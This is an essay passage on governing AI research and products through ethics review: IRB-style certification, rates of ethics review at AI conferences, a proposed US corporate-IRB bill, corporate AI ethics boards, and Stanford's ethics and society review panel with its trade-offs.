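*From Bench to Bedside*, on governing AI in health care, suggests that a committee modelled on the IRB could offer voluntary certification that AI systems are safe and ethical. A health ministry could then give buyers of certified systems some legal protection. This would reward companies for seeking certification, but a patient harmed by a certified system might find it harder to get compensation. The scheme could also encourage developers to look for a lenient committee, as the fees of commercial IRBs can.

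Even for research on people, ethics review in AI is inconsistent where nobody requires it. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to check papers from two major conferences. Among papers that had collected new data from people, about 54% at NeurIPS reported an independent ethics review, compared with 10% at AAAI. Some researchers may have had a review without mentioning it. NeurIPS has asked authors about ethics approval in a checklist since 2021, which may explain part of the gap.

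Legislators could give company boards the same kind of authority as IRBs. IAPP's *A push for meaningful corporate data research ethics reviews is underway* describes a US bill, introduced in 2019, that would have required online companies with at least 100 million users to have an IRB with the power to approve, modify or refuse psychological and behavioural research on those users. Congress didn't pass it. The bill would have covered experiments like Facebook's on its users' emotions, but not most decisions that AI systems make about people, because those aren't research.

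Until there is a law, a company serious about its board can at least make the board harder to overrule. It could let the board delay a launch by 60 days and require the chief executive to publish reasons for going ahead against its advice. Axon's board would then have had two months to object to the drones before the announcement. The company could still abolish these rules, but doing so would be public and embarrassing.

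### Harm to people outside the study

IRBs protect people who take part in research, but many of the worst effects of AI fall on people who never gave consent. A report summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that traditional research principles fit AI poorly because they assume a closer relationship between researcher and subject. Unlike a patient invited to join a trial, a teacher whose school buys an AI tutor or an employee whose boss installs a stress sensor may be unable to refuse.

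One response is to widen the IRB's job. In *Looking Beyond the IRB* (2025), Waeiss, Levi and colleagues agree that researchers should prevent harm to groups but disagree with a proposal to do this through large changes to IRBs. Their position is unsurprising, since all of them have been involved in Stanford's review, but a separate panel does have practical advantages. IRB members already miss many of the gaps in the applications they review, and adding open-ended questions would leave them less time for their existing ones. Stanford's panel can also bring in historians and political scientists, who would have little to say about most clinical trials.

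Separating the two reviews also causes problems. In the ESR's first year, 14 of the 35 statements on small projects discussed matters that belonged to the IRB, such as participants' consent. One researcher couldn't see the difference between the reviews and called the exchange "busy work". Some risks also fall under both reviews. If the consent chatbot in the asthma trial pressures patients to join, the IRB should consider the effect on those patients, and the ESR should consider what happens when other hospitals adopt the chatbot.

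It is also unclear who should represent society. Stanford's panel has consisted mostly of professors, and its designers list the absence of community members as an obvious limitation. Faculty may be good at imagining how a tutor could harm poor pupils, but they can't say which risks those pupils' parents would accept. Adding two parents would help a little, though lay members' experience on IRBs suggests the parents would need a specific task, such as judging whether the promised safeguards would matter in their children's school.

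The power to reject proposals is harder to justify for such a panel than for an IRB. Eleven of the 16 researchers interviewed at Stanford thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them strongly preferred that it work with the researchers first. Others, mainly engineers, feared that panels would block important questions because of harms that might never happen. One argued that a troubling technology is even more worth studying if somebody will build it anyway.

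That argument is fairly strong for early research and weak for products. Nobody can reliably predict what others will do with a new method for reading satellite images, so asking its inventors for safeguards makes more sense than forbidding the work. A company about to sell an armed drone knows much better what its customers will do with it. Stanford's panel mostly reviews projects whose harms are distant and uncertain, and it can delay their funding. The boards at Google and Axon advised companies that were much closer to putting products into use, and neither board could delay anything.
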